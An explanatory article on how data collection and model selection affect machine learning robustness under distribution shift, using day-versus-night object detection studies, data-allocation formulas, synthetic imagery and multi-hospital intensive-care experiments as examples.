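# How data collection and model selection affect machine learning under changed conditions

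## What does it mean to make a model robust to changed conditions?

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers gather inputs together with the correct answers, such as street photographs with every pedestrian marked, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. The model's usefulness then depends on how well it handles inputs it has never seen. It usually does about as well as it did in testing if those inputs come from the same conditions as the examples, but often does worse if they come from different conditions.

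*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) mentions a model for diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, that matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting there was poor. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, where "distribution" means how often each kind of input and answer occurs. Loosely, a model is robust if such a shift does not reduce its performance too much. To test whether a model is robust, researchers must first specify which shifts they mean and how large a drop in performance is too much.

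### Training, validation and test data

Developers normally divide their labelled examples at random into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They use the validation data to compare candidates, which may be different models, one model with different settings, or one model at different stages of training. They keep the test data aside until the end, then use them to estimate how often the finished model will err. The European Union's AI Act makes much the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

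The trick depends on the assumption that every example, past or future, comes independently from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d."). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats this assumption as the default and illustrates it with a cat detector that a company builds into a cat door and never updates. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the closed-world assumption and observe that system developers often make it.

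A random split makes the training, validation and test sets resemble one another, but it doesn't make them any more like the conditions where the model will be used. If nobody took photographs at night, the test set has no night photographs either, so the test score stays high even if the model would fail at night.

In an invented example, Detector A, a pedestrian detector for cars, finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night. In its test set, 90% of the pedestrians appear by day, so it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. A transport service then puts it into cars that meet half of their pedestrians at night, and its score falls to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%. It now misses 225 of every 1,000 pedestrians, compared with the 85 its test score implied. The score fell only because more of the pedestrians appear at night; the detector still finds the same percentage by day and the same percentage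 at night.

In a test of six current car models by the German automobile club ADAC, automatic emergency braking had trouble with pedestrians who wore reflective clothing at night (ntv, *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*, 2026). The result alone does not identify the cause, which could be the sensors, the braking logic or gaps in the training data.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. Let p stand for the distribution of the source data, meaning the data available for building the model, and q for the distribution of the target data, which come from the deployment conditions. The probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular answer splits into factors in two ways:

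p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of the input given the answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes the three standard kinds of shift, each of which changes one factor of the joint distribution p(x, y) and keeps the other fixed.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same: q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Pedestrians should still be labeled as pedestrians at night, so a perfect detector would lose no accuracy. Real detectors only approximate the correct rule, and they tend to do so worst where they had few training examples.

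In a label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same (q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y)). For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but flu patients have the same symptoms. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. When 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, about 17% of coughing patients have it. When 30% of all patients have flu, about 63% of coughing patients do. A model trained on summer patients will therefore underestimate the probability of flu in January.

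In a concept shift, the inputs keep their frequencies but the right answer to a given input changes, so q(x) = p(x) while q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the correct name for the same drink may differ by region. A model cannot work out the correct local name from a picture of the drink, however many pictures it has seen.

Actual shifts are often mixtures of these types, and a developer who classifies a shift as one type is making an assumption about the situation. Some assumption is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that whatever people called a cat is now a dog. The inputs alone would not reveal the change. The textbook concludes that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some restriction on how source and target data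 relate.

A different way of describing shifts suits detector A better. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) treat data as a mixture of domains. A domain is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, one camera or one region. The distribution within each domain stays the same, but the proportions of the domains vary. If every domain met in use also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion, Koh and colleagues call the change a subpopulation shift. Assuming that detector A's training data have the same make-up as its test set, it faces such a shift, because day and night have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in the data but 0.5 each in service.

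For such shifts, Koh and colleagues usually judge a model by its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the domain where it does worst. For detector A, this is 60%. Gaps in real data can be similar in size. In one of their examples, a model that classifies land use from satellite images is 55.3% accurate on the Americas and 32.8% accurate on Africa.

If detector A's training data had contained no night images, the problem would be what Koh and colleagues call domain generalization, where the model meets domains absent from training. In their tumour-detection dataset, for example, the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another. The category has no sharp boundary, since a domain can be present in the training data but so rare that it is nearly absent.

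### A definition with a tolerance

For a long time, each group of researchers defined "robust" to suit its own needs. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found uses ranging from accuracy on a test set to resistance to deliberate attacks. They also cite an international standard for neural networks that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. No model could meet that definition because, as Freiesleben and Grote point out, every model's performance drops under some deployment conditions.

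Freiesleben and Grote's own definition has four parts. The target is the thing that should stay stable. The modifier is the thing that changes, and the domain is the range of changes under consideration (a different use of the word from Koh and colleagues'). The tolerance is how much movement in the target is acceptable. A target is robust to a modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, leaving off the subscripts:

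for all m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

T is the target, M is the modifier, and D is the set of modifier values under consideration, with m being any one of them. In the mathematics of causation, do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m, as in an experiment, rather than just observing that value. T | do(M) = m is the target after this intervention. The function d measures the distance between the target before and after the intervention, and α is the tolerance, a nonnegative number.

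For detector A, let T be the percentage of pedestrians it finds and M the share of pedestrians who appear at night. At a night share of m, T is 95 − 35m. In the test set, m = 0.1 and T = 91.5. Suppose the operator accepts a change in T of up to 5 percentage points (α) and wants to cover any night share from zero to one half (D). At m = 0.5, T is 14 points lower than in the test set, so detector A is not robust in this sense. It would be robust if the operator kept the night share at or below 24%, because T would then stay at 86.6% or better. Whether the detector is robust therefore depends on D and α, which people choose. Freiesleben and Grote expect a much smaller tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out e-mails from fraudulent publishers.

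The formula counts every value in D equally, however unlikely, so one bad case is enough to break robustness. With an ordinary distance, improvements also count as changes, so at a tolerance of 3 points, detector A would fail by doing 3.5 points better in an all-day service. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, avoid this by requiring only that performance not fall below a permitted level. A detector that found 60% of pedestrians both by day and at night would be perfectly robust to the time of day but useless. Freiesleben and Grote accept this. They define robustness relative to the model's performance under its original conditions, and consider it worth assessing only once that performance is good.

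The choice of target matters as much. Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what" from "robustness to what", and illustrate the first with a video filter for children, where letting a harmful video through is worse than blocking a harmless one. Detector A's percentages count missed pedestrians but ignore false alarms, so a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would score 100% day and night.

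All of this concerns average performance. A stronger requirement is that no small change to an input should change the model's prediction. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that a strict form of this requirement is self-defeating. Suppose that any realistic image can be turned into any other by gradual steps that all look realistic, and that the prediction must never change between images closer than some fixed distance. Then a detector that reports a pedestrian in one image must also report one in the next, and eventually in every realistic image. A tolerance on average performance avoids this problem because it allows the prediction to change at some point between images.

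### Testing robustness and improving it

Freiesleben and Grote distinguish between testing a model's robustness and improving it, two activities that the word "robustness" tends to blur. Testing means checking whether a finished model meets a standard. In their example, auditors take a model that detects COVID-19 in X-ray images and run it on images from other makes of X-ray machine. If it does about equally well on all of them, they have more reason to trust it in a new clinic. Improving means building a new model in a different way. For the X-ray model, developers might add copies of the training images with altered backgrounds, if earlier experiments had shown that this helps across machines.

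A robustifying strategy, also called an "amelioration strategy", is a choice made while building a model that improves its performance under changed conditions, compared with the default choice. The comparison always assumes particular deployment conditions, so a choice that improves a model's performance on a night bus service might make no difference on a school run, or might make performance worse.

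A strategy can also work without making the model robust. Suppose a new way of building detector A lifted its score in the half-night service from 77.5% to 82% and left its test score at 91.5%. That would be a real improvement, about 45 fewer missed pedestrians in every 1,000. The detector would still fail the 5-point test. (Effective robustness, a measure that appears in many experiments, differs from both: it is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary test accuracy would predict.)

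### Where the choices fall in building a model

Freiesleben and Grote divide the building of a model into four stages. Developers first decide what the model should predict, from which inputs, and how to score its errors. They then collect and prepare data, train candidate models and select one, and finally deploy it. At two of these stages, developers can try to make the model more robust without a new training algorithm.

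A model's robustness to changed conditions depends partly on how its data is collected. The default is to use data that is cheap or already available, which for a pedestrian detector probably means a lot of daytime driving. The alternative is to send the cars out at night. Dive into Deep Learning describes how badly the default can go. A start-up wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students instead. The two groups were easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormones, diet and much else besides the disease. The textbook, some of whose authors advised the company, says the usual statistical corrections were unlikely to fix the problem.

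European Union law partly governs this stage. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires data sets for high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently representative" and to take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the systems are meant to be used. The rule covers validation and testing data as well as training data, so it also affects how developers choose between models.

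Developers can also make a model more robust through model selection. They train many candidates with different settings and by default keep the one with the lowest average error on the validation set. If that set comes from a random split of detector A's data, a gain of one percentage point in daytime accuracy counts as much as a gain of nine points at night. In the service where half the images are taken at night, a one-point gain would count the same in either condition. Developers can change the selection criterion without changing the training. They can select on night images only, on accuracy in the group where the model does worst (worst-group accuracy), or on an average that gives more weight to errors on inputs that are more common in deployment than in the validation set (importance weights).

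Freiesleben and Grote add that the deployed model is usually the one with the lowest test error. Choosing a model this way turns the test set into a second validation set, so the test score is no longer an independent estimate of the model's performance, even under unchanged conditions.

Other strategies for making a model robust include data augmentation (adding altered copies of existing examples), changing the training objective, and adapting the model after deployment. Collecting different data and selecting by a different criterion both happen before anyone relies on the model, and both draw on the same labelled examples. The developers of detector A can train on a labelled night photograph or use it to compare candidates, but a photograph they have trained on no longer gives a fair comparison.

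## How much does it help to train on data from the deployment conditions?

The most direct way to prepare a detector for night use is to train it on labelled night images. Researchers have measured the benefit by training the same detector on different sets of images and testing each version at night. Night images usually help, but how much depends on the task, and combining them with day images does not always produce the best night detector.

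### The gap between day-trained and night-trained detectors

Kennerley, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *2PCNet*, made the comparison on BDD100K, a large public collection of dashboard-camera images. They scored detectors by average precision (AP). A detector draws boxes around objects and assigns a confidence to each box. Including lower-confidence boxes finds more objects but also raises more false alarms. AP summarizes this trade-off in one number, which would be 100 for a detector that found every object without a false alarm.

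Training a detector on labelled night images instead of labelled day images raised its average precision (AP) on night images from 41.1 to 46.2, averaged across object types. The gain was 11 points for traffic lights, 7 for cars and only 2 for pedestrians. On a stricter version of AP, which also rewards tightly fitting bounding boxes, the score rose from 22.1 to 23.9.

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement for pedestrian detection in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*. They used EuroCity Persons, which contains street images from 31 European cities, and measured the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. Pedestron, a detector trained on daytime images, missed 14% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. After further training on 4,000 labelled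 night images, it missed 14% at night as well. The night-time miss rate of a second detector, YOLO26, fell from 19% to 16%.

The gain may be larger partly because these detectors trained on day images first and then on night images, whereas the night-trained detector on BDD100K had no labelled day images. The two studies also used different cities, detectors and measures, so their results are only roughly comparable.

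### How much of the gap closes without night labels

Labelling accounts for much of the cost of night data, because people also find it hard to see what is in a dark image. Kennerley and colleagues therefore asked how well a detector could perform when trained on labelled day images and unlabelled night images.

Their method, 2PCNet, uses two copies of a detector, called the student and the teacher. The student first trains on labelled day images, some of them artificially darkened, blurred or overlaid with glare. The teacher starts as a copy of the trained student. The teacher then marks objects in the unlabelled night images, and the student trains on those marks as if they were labels, alongside the day images. During this stage, the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's.

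The weakness of such schemes is that the student trains on the teacher's mistakes and then passes them back to the teacher. A plain version ended at 31.7 AP, well below the 41.1 of the detector trained only on daytime images. Giving the student the teacher's low-confidence detections as well as its confident ones, but with less weight, was alone enough to raise the score to 45.2. Adding the altered day images and a schedule that starts with shrunken night images, so that the student trains on small objects, raised it to 46.4.

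On the looser measure, 2PCNet recovered the whole gap between day labels and night labels. On the stricter one it scored 23.5, recovering 1.4 points of the 1.8-point gap. Night labels may still be useful, since 2PCNet learned from all the day labels and the night-trained detector had none of them. A detector trained on both sets of labels might have beaten either, but the paper doesn't report one. 2PCNet's result is also unusual, as three of the four other adaptation methods in the same comparison scored below the detector trained only on day data. A developer who uses 2PCNet doesn't have to label night images but still has to drive at night to collect them.

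### Night only, mixed, or day first

A developer who does have labelled night images must decide how to combine them with the day images. Iaboni and Abichandani (2026), in *Tri-Modal Fusion Transformers for UAV-based Object Detection*, trained three versions of a detector that finds vehicles from a drone. Their dataset has 6,412 day images and 4,077 night images. The scores are AP, on the stricter version:

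| Training images | Score at night | Score on day and night together |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 70.5 | 79.0 |
| Night only | 84.5 | 77.5 |
| Day and night | 80.0 | 82.2 |

Training on night images raised the score at night by 14 points, far more than on BDD100K. The drone also carried a thermal camera and an event camera (a sensor that records changes in brightness), and both work in the dark. The gap would probably have been wider with only a colour camera. The model trained on the mixed set had the best overall score but scored 4.5 points lower at night than the one trained only on night images, even though the mixed set contained those same images. The paper reports 84.2 elsewhere for what seems to be the same model trained on the full set, two points more than in this comparison, so differences of a point or two mean little here.

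The order of training can matter too. In *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections*, Alam, Hasan and colleagues (2025) had 20,000 day and 10,000 night training images from fisheye cameras, which capture a whole road junction at once. Every run began with a detector already trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. Training next on day images and last on night images gave the best AP at night, 76.0, compared with 74.8 for training on a mixture and 57.3 for training on night images alone. The three methods ranked the same at all three image resolutions they tried.

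The runs also differed in other ways. The night-only detector was trained without the fisheye day images and 36,000 day images from BDD100K, so its poor score is due more to having too few road images than to using night images. The mixed run included 520 extra day images with machine-made labels. A day-then-night run that also had those images scored 75.6, which narrows its lead over the mixed run to 0.8 points. Alam and colleagues tested their day-only detector only on day images, so their figures cannot show what the night images added. They also found that many vehicles in the night images had no label, so a detector could lose points for finding a real car.

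Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020), in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, went further and trained separate networks for day and night images. The networks had to decide whether pictures from trail cameras at watering places in Texas contained an animal. The day network was 94% accurate and the night network 98%, which the paper summarizes as 96%. A single network trained on both sets of images was 91% accurate.

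That five-point lead is probably too large. The 96% appears to be an unweighted average of the two networks' accuracies, but the test set had 1,239 day images and only 300 night ones. By the paper's counts, the two networks together got 1,448 of the 1,539 images right, or 94%. If the joint network's 91% is a share of all images, the lead is three points. The researchers also cropped the day images around the water but left the night images whole, so the joint network had to handle two kinds of framing as well as the difference in light.

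Night was the easier condition for these cameras. An infrared flash lit the foreground and washed out the background, so the night scenes looked much alike, while the day scenes changed with the weather and shadows. *ShadowWolf* (2025) also reports generally better detection at night for cameras that photograph wolves, comparing 334 night images with 806 day images. This was apparently because the infrared light reached only about 15 metres, so distant wolves did not show up at all. A developer who assumes that night images are harder could therefore collect the wrong data.

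### Why mixing did not always win

In principle, more data should not hurt, because a model could learn one rule for day and another for night. The two are easy to tell apart, and a small network that Alam and colleagues trained on 1,000 images did so without error on the rest. But an ordinary detector has a single set of parameters, which training adjusts to lower the average error over all the training images.

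Two-thirds of the images in the fisheye data were taken during the day. If a change to the parameters lowers the day error by 1 point and raises the night error by 1.5 points, the average error falls by ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1.5, or about 0.17 points, so training will tend to keep the change even though it makes the detector worse at night. If the detector trains on the night images last and alone, the day images no longer count toward the average, and the detector still keeps much of what it learned from them. This fits Alam and colleagues' explanation that a single model struggles to learn two such different sets of features at once, but none of the three studies tested that explanation directly. A larger model might be better able to learn both sets, but larger models did no better on the drone data, where they seemed to overfit.

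The choice also depends on how the detector will be used. A night specialist is useful only if something can reliably select it at the right moment, and its scores are for night conditions. For a drone that flies at all hours with one detector, the mixture was the best of the three. The mixture would also be a sensible choice for an operator who cared most about the worse of the two conditions, because its scores were close together, at 84.0 by day and 80.0 at night.

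### A formula for a group's error

These experiments compare a few fixed sets of images. A developer planning a collection needs to know what the next thousand images would bring. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for this. They divide the data into groups, such as day and night, and model the error on group g as

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

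The number of training examples from group g is n_g, and the total across all groups is n. The first term falls as n_g grows. The second falls as n grows, whichever group the new examples come from. The third, δ_g, stays constant however much data is added. The values σ_g² and τ_g² set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how quickly they shrink.

One of the paper's examples gives a reason for having two separate terms. Suppose a quantity rises with x at the same rate in two groups but starts from a different level in each. Data from both groups help to estimate the shared rate, but only a group's own data help to estimate its starting level. For a pedestrian detector, one might guess that day and night images share the shape of a person but not the look of a figure in headlights.

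Take an invented detector whose error at night is

0.05 + 3/√(night images) + 1/√(all images)

With 1,000 night images out of 10,000, the three terms are 0.05, 0.095 and 0.01, so the night error is 15.5%. Adding 3,000 night images would reduce it to 10.6%, while adding 3,000 day images instead would reduce it only to 15.4%.

Day images cannot make up for missing night images in this case. Even an unlimited number of day images would only remove the last term and leave the error at 14.5%, which the developer could also reach with about 250 extra night images. But each additional night image helps less than the last. The first 3,000 extra would lower the error by almost 5 points, to 10.6%, and another 3,000 would lower it only to 9.4%. Collecting more images cannot bring the error below 5%. For that, the developer would need a better camera, cleaner labels or a different model.

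Real tasks differ widely in how much a group's own data matter. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training many models on subsets with different sizes and group proportions. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, the exponent p was near one half for both groups, as in the invented case, so doubling a group's own examples cuts the first term by about 29%. Examples from the other group contributed almost nothing. For skin images, p was 0.20 for patients aged 55 and over, so doubling their examples cuts the term by only 13%. For book reviews, course records and census data, the total number of examples mattered more than the group's own number.

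The fitted values are unreliable because quite different combinations can describe the same results, and Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into any single value. The formula also assumes that extra data never make a model worse, which is not always true. Whether the balance between groups matters at all depends on the case.

### What share of the images should come from the night

The formula also gives the best division of a fixed number of images. Let γ_g be the share of group g in actual use. The developer wants to minimise the average error in use, which is each group's error multiplied by γ_g and added up. If the total stays fixed, the second and third terms don't change, so only the first matters. At the best division, moving one image from the day to the night would gain exactly as much at night as it lost by day. If the exponent p is the same for all groups, this happens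 when each group's share of the training set is proportional to

(γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

If 10% of use is at night, p is one half, and day and night have the same σ², the formula gives night images a share of about 19% of the data, nearly twice night's share of use. The first few images of a rare condition improve the model so much that collecting more than a proportional number is worthwhile, even for a developer who cares only about average performance.

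Suppose the day error in the invented case follows the same formula as the night error. If 1,000 of 10,000 training images come from the night, the night error is 15.5% and the average error in use is 9.8%. With 1,900 night images, the night error falls to about 12.9%, but the average falls only to 9.7%. Rolf and colleagues found the same pattern in their data: over a wide middle range of proportions, the average error changed little while the errors of the separate groups changed considerably. A developer can therefore often help the weaker group without raising the average error much. Near the extremes, the average error also rose. For the animals and vehicles, it rose sharply once animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set.

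Developers who cannot collect more night images can give more weight to errors on the ones they have. Rolf and colleagues tried two such methods. Both helped most when a group was almost absent from the training data, but neither helped as much as dividing the training set well among the groups. On the book reviews, reweighting increased the errors.

A developer needs the formula's values before the main data collection begins. Rolf and colleagues tested whether a small pilot sample could supply them. They fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books, then used it to recommend how to divide a new training set between the genres to minimize the worse group's error. On average, the recommended division produced a lower error for the worse group than equal shares or the shares found in the population. But the recommendation varied with the pilot sample, especially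 for larger training sets. Over ten repetitions with different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost nothing to 82% for a set of 40,000. A pilot of this size may therefore help in planning a small next batch of data, but it is unreliable for planning a collection eight times its size.

### Synthetic night images

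A developer can make night images by computer instead of driving at night to collect them. One way is to alter labelled day images so that they look like night. The pedestrians stay in the same places, so the original labels still apply.

Yang, Zhen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Nighttime Vehicle Detection with Day-to-Night Style Transfer and Labeling-Free Augmentation*, studied roadside cameras in the countryside, where headlights are often the only light. They trained a network to translate real day images into the style of night scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator that models headlight beams. After further training, a standard detector's average precision on real night images rose from 25.9 to 75.8.

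The translated images probably account for only part of the improvement. The training set contained 124 real night images as well as 163 translated ones, and Yang and colleagues did not train a detector on the real images alone. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the study's labels. The study grouped SUVs, vans and pick-ups with lorries, but the original detector had learned to class many of them as cars, which lowered its score. The test set had 38 images.

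George and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on EuroCity Persons. Pedestron missed 20% of pedestrians at night before any night training and 14% after training on 4,000 real night images. They also used three methods to translate 4,266 labelled day images into night images. After training on images from their own method, Pedestron missed 16%, which is two-thirds of the gain from real images. With the other two methods it missed 21% and 37%, which is worse than with no night training.

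The two methods failed because they damaged the content of the images. One translator often made scenes so dark that pedestrians lost their detail, and the other added artefacts and distorted people. The detector then learns from regions that are labelled as pedestrians but no longer clearly show them. George and colleagues guarded against this by penalising their translator whenever a fixed detector could no longer find the labelled pedestrians in the translated image. How convincing the images look overall is a poor guide to whether they will improve the detector. One of the two failed methods produced images much closer to real night images than the other did, on a standard measure of resemblance, but still did not help.

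When George and colleagues added about 850 labelled real night images to the synthetic ones, Pedestron missed 14%, the same as with all 4,000. They did not train it on the 850 real images alone, so we don't know how much the synthetic images contributed. Results with the other translators suggest that the real images accounted for much of the improvement, since adding the same number of them reduced the miss rate from 21% to 16% with one translator and from 37% to 19% with another. George and colleagues also did not retrain the detector on the same day images without translating them, which would have separated the effect of darkness from that of extra street scenes. Their translator was itself trained on real night photographs, so the method reduces the need for labels more than the need to collect images.

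Another approach is to insert generated pedestrians into real night scenes without people, which are easy to get. Vobecký, Hurych and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Dummies for Urban Dataset Augmentation*, built a generator that draws a person in a chosen pose and clothing and blends the figure into a given background. They then trained a network small enough to run on a chip in a car to recognise people at night, varying the number of real and generated examples of people. The table shows the share of people that the network missed when it raised a false alarm on 10% of the pictures without people, averaged over five runs.

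| Real night examples | No generated examples | 5,000 generated | 10,000 generated | 20,000 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 49% | 46% | 52% |
| 100 | 62% | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| 12,000 | 28% | 24% | 25% | 22% |

Adding generated people to 100 real examples cut the miss rate by up to 20 points. Adding 900 more real examples instead cut it by 28 points, a larger reduction than even 20,000 generated ones achieved. With 1,000 real examples, the generated people made almost no difference, and the largest batch made results slightly worse. With 12,000, they helped again, by up to 6 points, which is hard to explain and may partly be chance. The pattern was more regular when the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of the pictures. The largest reductions were then 16, 6 and 4 points with 100, 1,000 and 12,000 real examples.

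The inserted figures helped most when there were no real examples of people at night. In a separate test with a full-sized detector and labelled day images only, they reduced the share of pedestrians missed at night from 41.9% to 25.0%.

### Generated driving scenes in 2025 and 2026

Newer generators produce whole driving scenes, including video. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) describes a system from the chip maker NVIDIA that turns a map-like outline of a road and its traffic into realistic footage. Adding this footage to real training data improved 3D object detection whether the real dataset was small or large, and also in rain, in fog and at night. Labelled real data is scarce in these conditions. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes a severe scarcity of labelled real images in fog, which limits both training and testing.

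Generated scenes also help with rare objects. In *SynthDrive* (2025), adding 20% more data as synthetic scenes raised average precision by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles, which were rare in the real data.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of generated images with real ones. It rebuilt real driving scenes in a simulator, then used a generator to make the simulator images look real. A detector trained on the raw simulator images scored 6.9 on real images. Trained on the generated versions, it scored 33.9, about 90% of the 37.6 it reached when trained on the original real images. Training on both the originals and the generated versions raised the score only to 38.6, as one would expect when both sets show the same scenes. The experiment measures how well a generator can replace existing footage, which is easier than generating conditions it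 has little footage of.

Other results from 2025 still favour real images where a developer can get them. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) compared seven mixtures of real and simulated data from event cameras. On real test data, detection improved steadily as the real share grew. On the validation set, almost half of which was simulated, the score dropped sharply for the mixture with the most real data, so a developer who used that set to choose a model would have rejected one of the best for real use.

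In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), adding synthetic night images made a detector worse if all its training images were synthetic. Detectors trained on a mixture of synthetic and real images did well in both ordinary and difficult conditions. In one night photograph, they found a runway that the detector trained only on real images had missed.

### What experience with self-driving fleets can show

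Self-driving companies can collect deployment data on a much larger scale. Before opening a service in a snowy city, a company can send test cars there for a winter, label what they record and add it to the training data. If the cars drive well in snow after the service opens, their performance on real roads is still weaker evidence for the value of the snow data than the experiments with day and night images.

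Over the same winter, the company has probably changed its sensors, its software and its rules about when the cars stay parked. Any of these could explain the good result. The company will also tend to wait until the cars do well before it opens, so the services people can judge may never include cities where a winter of data collection was not enough.

A controlled test would need two models of the same design, trained on the same number of images. One model's training set would include 10,000 images of snow in place of 10,000 of the other's clear-weather images. The company would then test both models on the same stored recordings of snowy streets, from places that appear in neither training set. It would not have to put the weaker model on the road.

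## When does adding data make a model worse?

Adding data sometimes makes a model worse, usually when the data come from a new source, such as a second hospital. Rolf and colleagues' formula assumes this never happens. It can happen because the new source is so unlike the deployment conditions that adding it makes the training data as a whole less like them. It can also happen because the data carry traces of where they came from, and the model uses those traces to predict the answer. Many of the experiments come from medicine, where a single hospital often has too few patients, so developers pool records from several.

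### When new data outweigh the old

Suppose a developer has 4,000 records from the place where the model will be used and adds 12,000 from elsewhere. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes the effect in terms of a distance between the training data and the deployment data. In the simplest case, a mixture's distance is the average of its sources' distances, weighted by their size. If the local records have a distance of 0.1 and the others 0.5, the addition raises the distance from 0.1 to 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4.

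Under standard measures of distance, a mixture of sources can be closer to the deployment data than the weighted average of the sources' distances. This can happen, for instance, if one hospital's patients are older than the deployment patients and another's are younger. Shen and colleagues prove that adding a source still cannot reduce the distance if that source is far enough away to outweigh this effect. A larger distance raises a theoretical upper limit on the model's error, but the error itself may fall, because a model fitted to more examples is less affected by chance variation in its sample.

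Shen and colleagues tried these quantities on US census data, with models that predict people's income level. They trained on 4,000 records from South Dakota, added 12,000 from California, and tested on other people from South Dakota. Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five types of model, and did not fall significantly for the fifth. On a test set that mixed records from both states, the same addition raised the accuracy of one of those four types from 76.8% to 78.4%. A likely reason for the drop in South Dakota is that similar people earn different amounts in the two states, and a single model trained on both sets of records fits California more closely because it had three times as many.

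In a variation, the training set mixed the two states from the start and kept their proportions fixed as it grew. Accuracy on South Dakota rose steadily but stayed below the best score from the runs that began with South Dakota alone. A developer who saw only the rising curve would not know that a smaller, local training set could do better.

### Twelve intensive-care units

In the paper's main experiment, Shen and colleagues trained three types of model to predict death in intensive care: logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability; LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees; and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences of measurements. Their data came from the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 patient stays in eICU, a database of US intensive-care records. They used 1,500 stays from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. Each result is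 an average over 25 runs.

They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Pair every patient who died with every patient who survived. Then

AUC = (pairs in which the patient who died has the higher predicted risk) / (all pairs)

A model that guesses at random scores about 0.5, and one that ranks every death above every survival scores 1.

Adding a second hospital's 1,500 stays doubled the training set. *The Data Addition Dilemma* reports how this changed the AUC of logistic regression for all 132 combinations of a test hospital and an added hospital. The AUC fell in only 23 combinations, by at most 0.023, and the largest gain was 0.079. Hospital 188 accounted for eight of the 23 losses, more than any other hospital. The effect also depended on the test hospital. Data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.079 but lowered it at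 hospital 420 by 0.012. The other two types of model also showed both gains and losses.

Changes of a hundredth or two may be partly chance. Most of these hospitals had death rates of 5–10%, so a test set of 400 stays contained only about 20 to 40 deaths.

### Choosing a source by its similarity

A developer would like to know which hospital to add before paying for its data. Shen and colleagues proposed a score that requires only a small sample. They train a classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from the target hospital's, then take the average probability it gives that the candidate's records come from the candidate:

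score = average of s(x, y) over the candidate's records

Here s(x, y) is the classifier's probability for a record with inputs x and outcome y. The score is about 0.5 if the two hospitals are alike, because the classifier can only guess, and close to 1 if they are easy to tell apart. Scores from 100 records agreed closely with scores from 2,000 (a correlation of 0.97).

The score was only a weak guide to performance. When a model was trained on one hospital's data and tested on another's, the correlation between the score and the change in AUC was −0.30, so the score accounts for about 9% of the variation (0.30 squared). It was still a better guide than the patients' age, sex and race or the hospitals' death rates, none of which had a significant correlation with the change. The −0.30 also comes from replacing one hospital's data with another's, whereas the developer wants to add data. The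 effects of replacing and adding data are only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.47.

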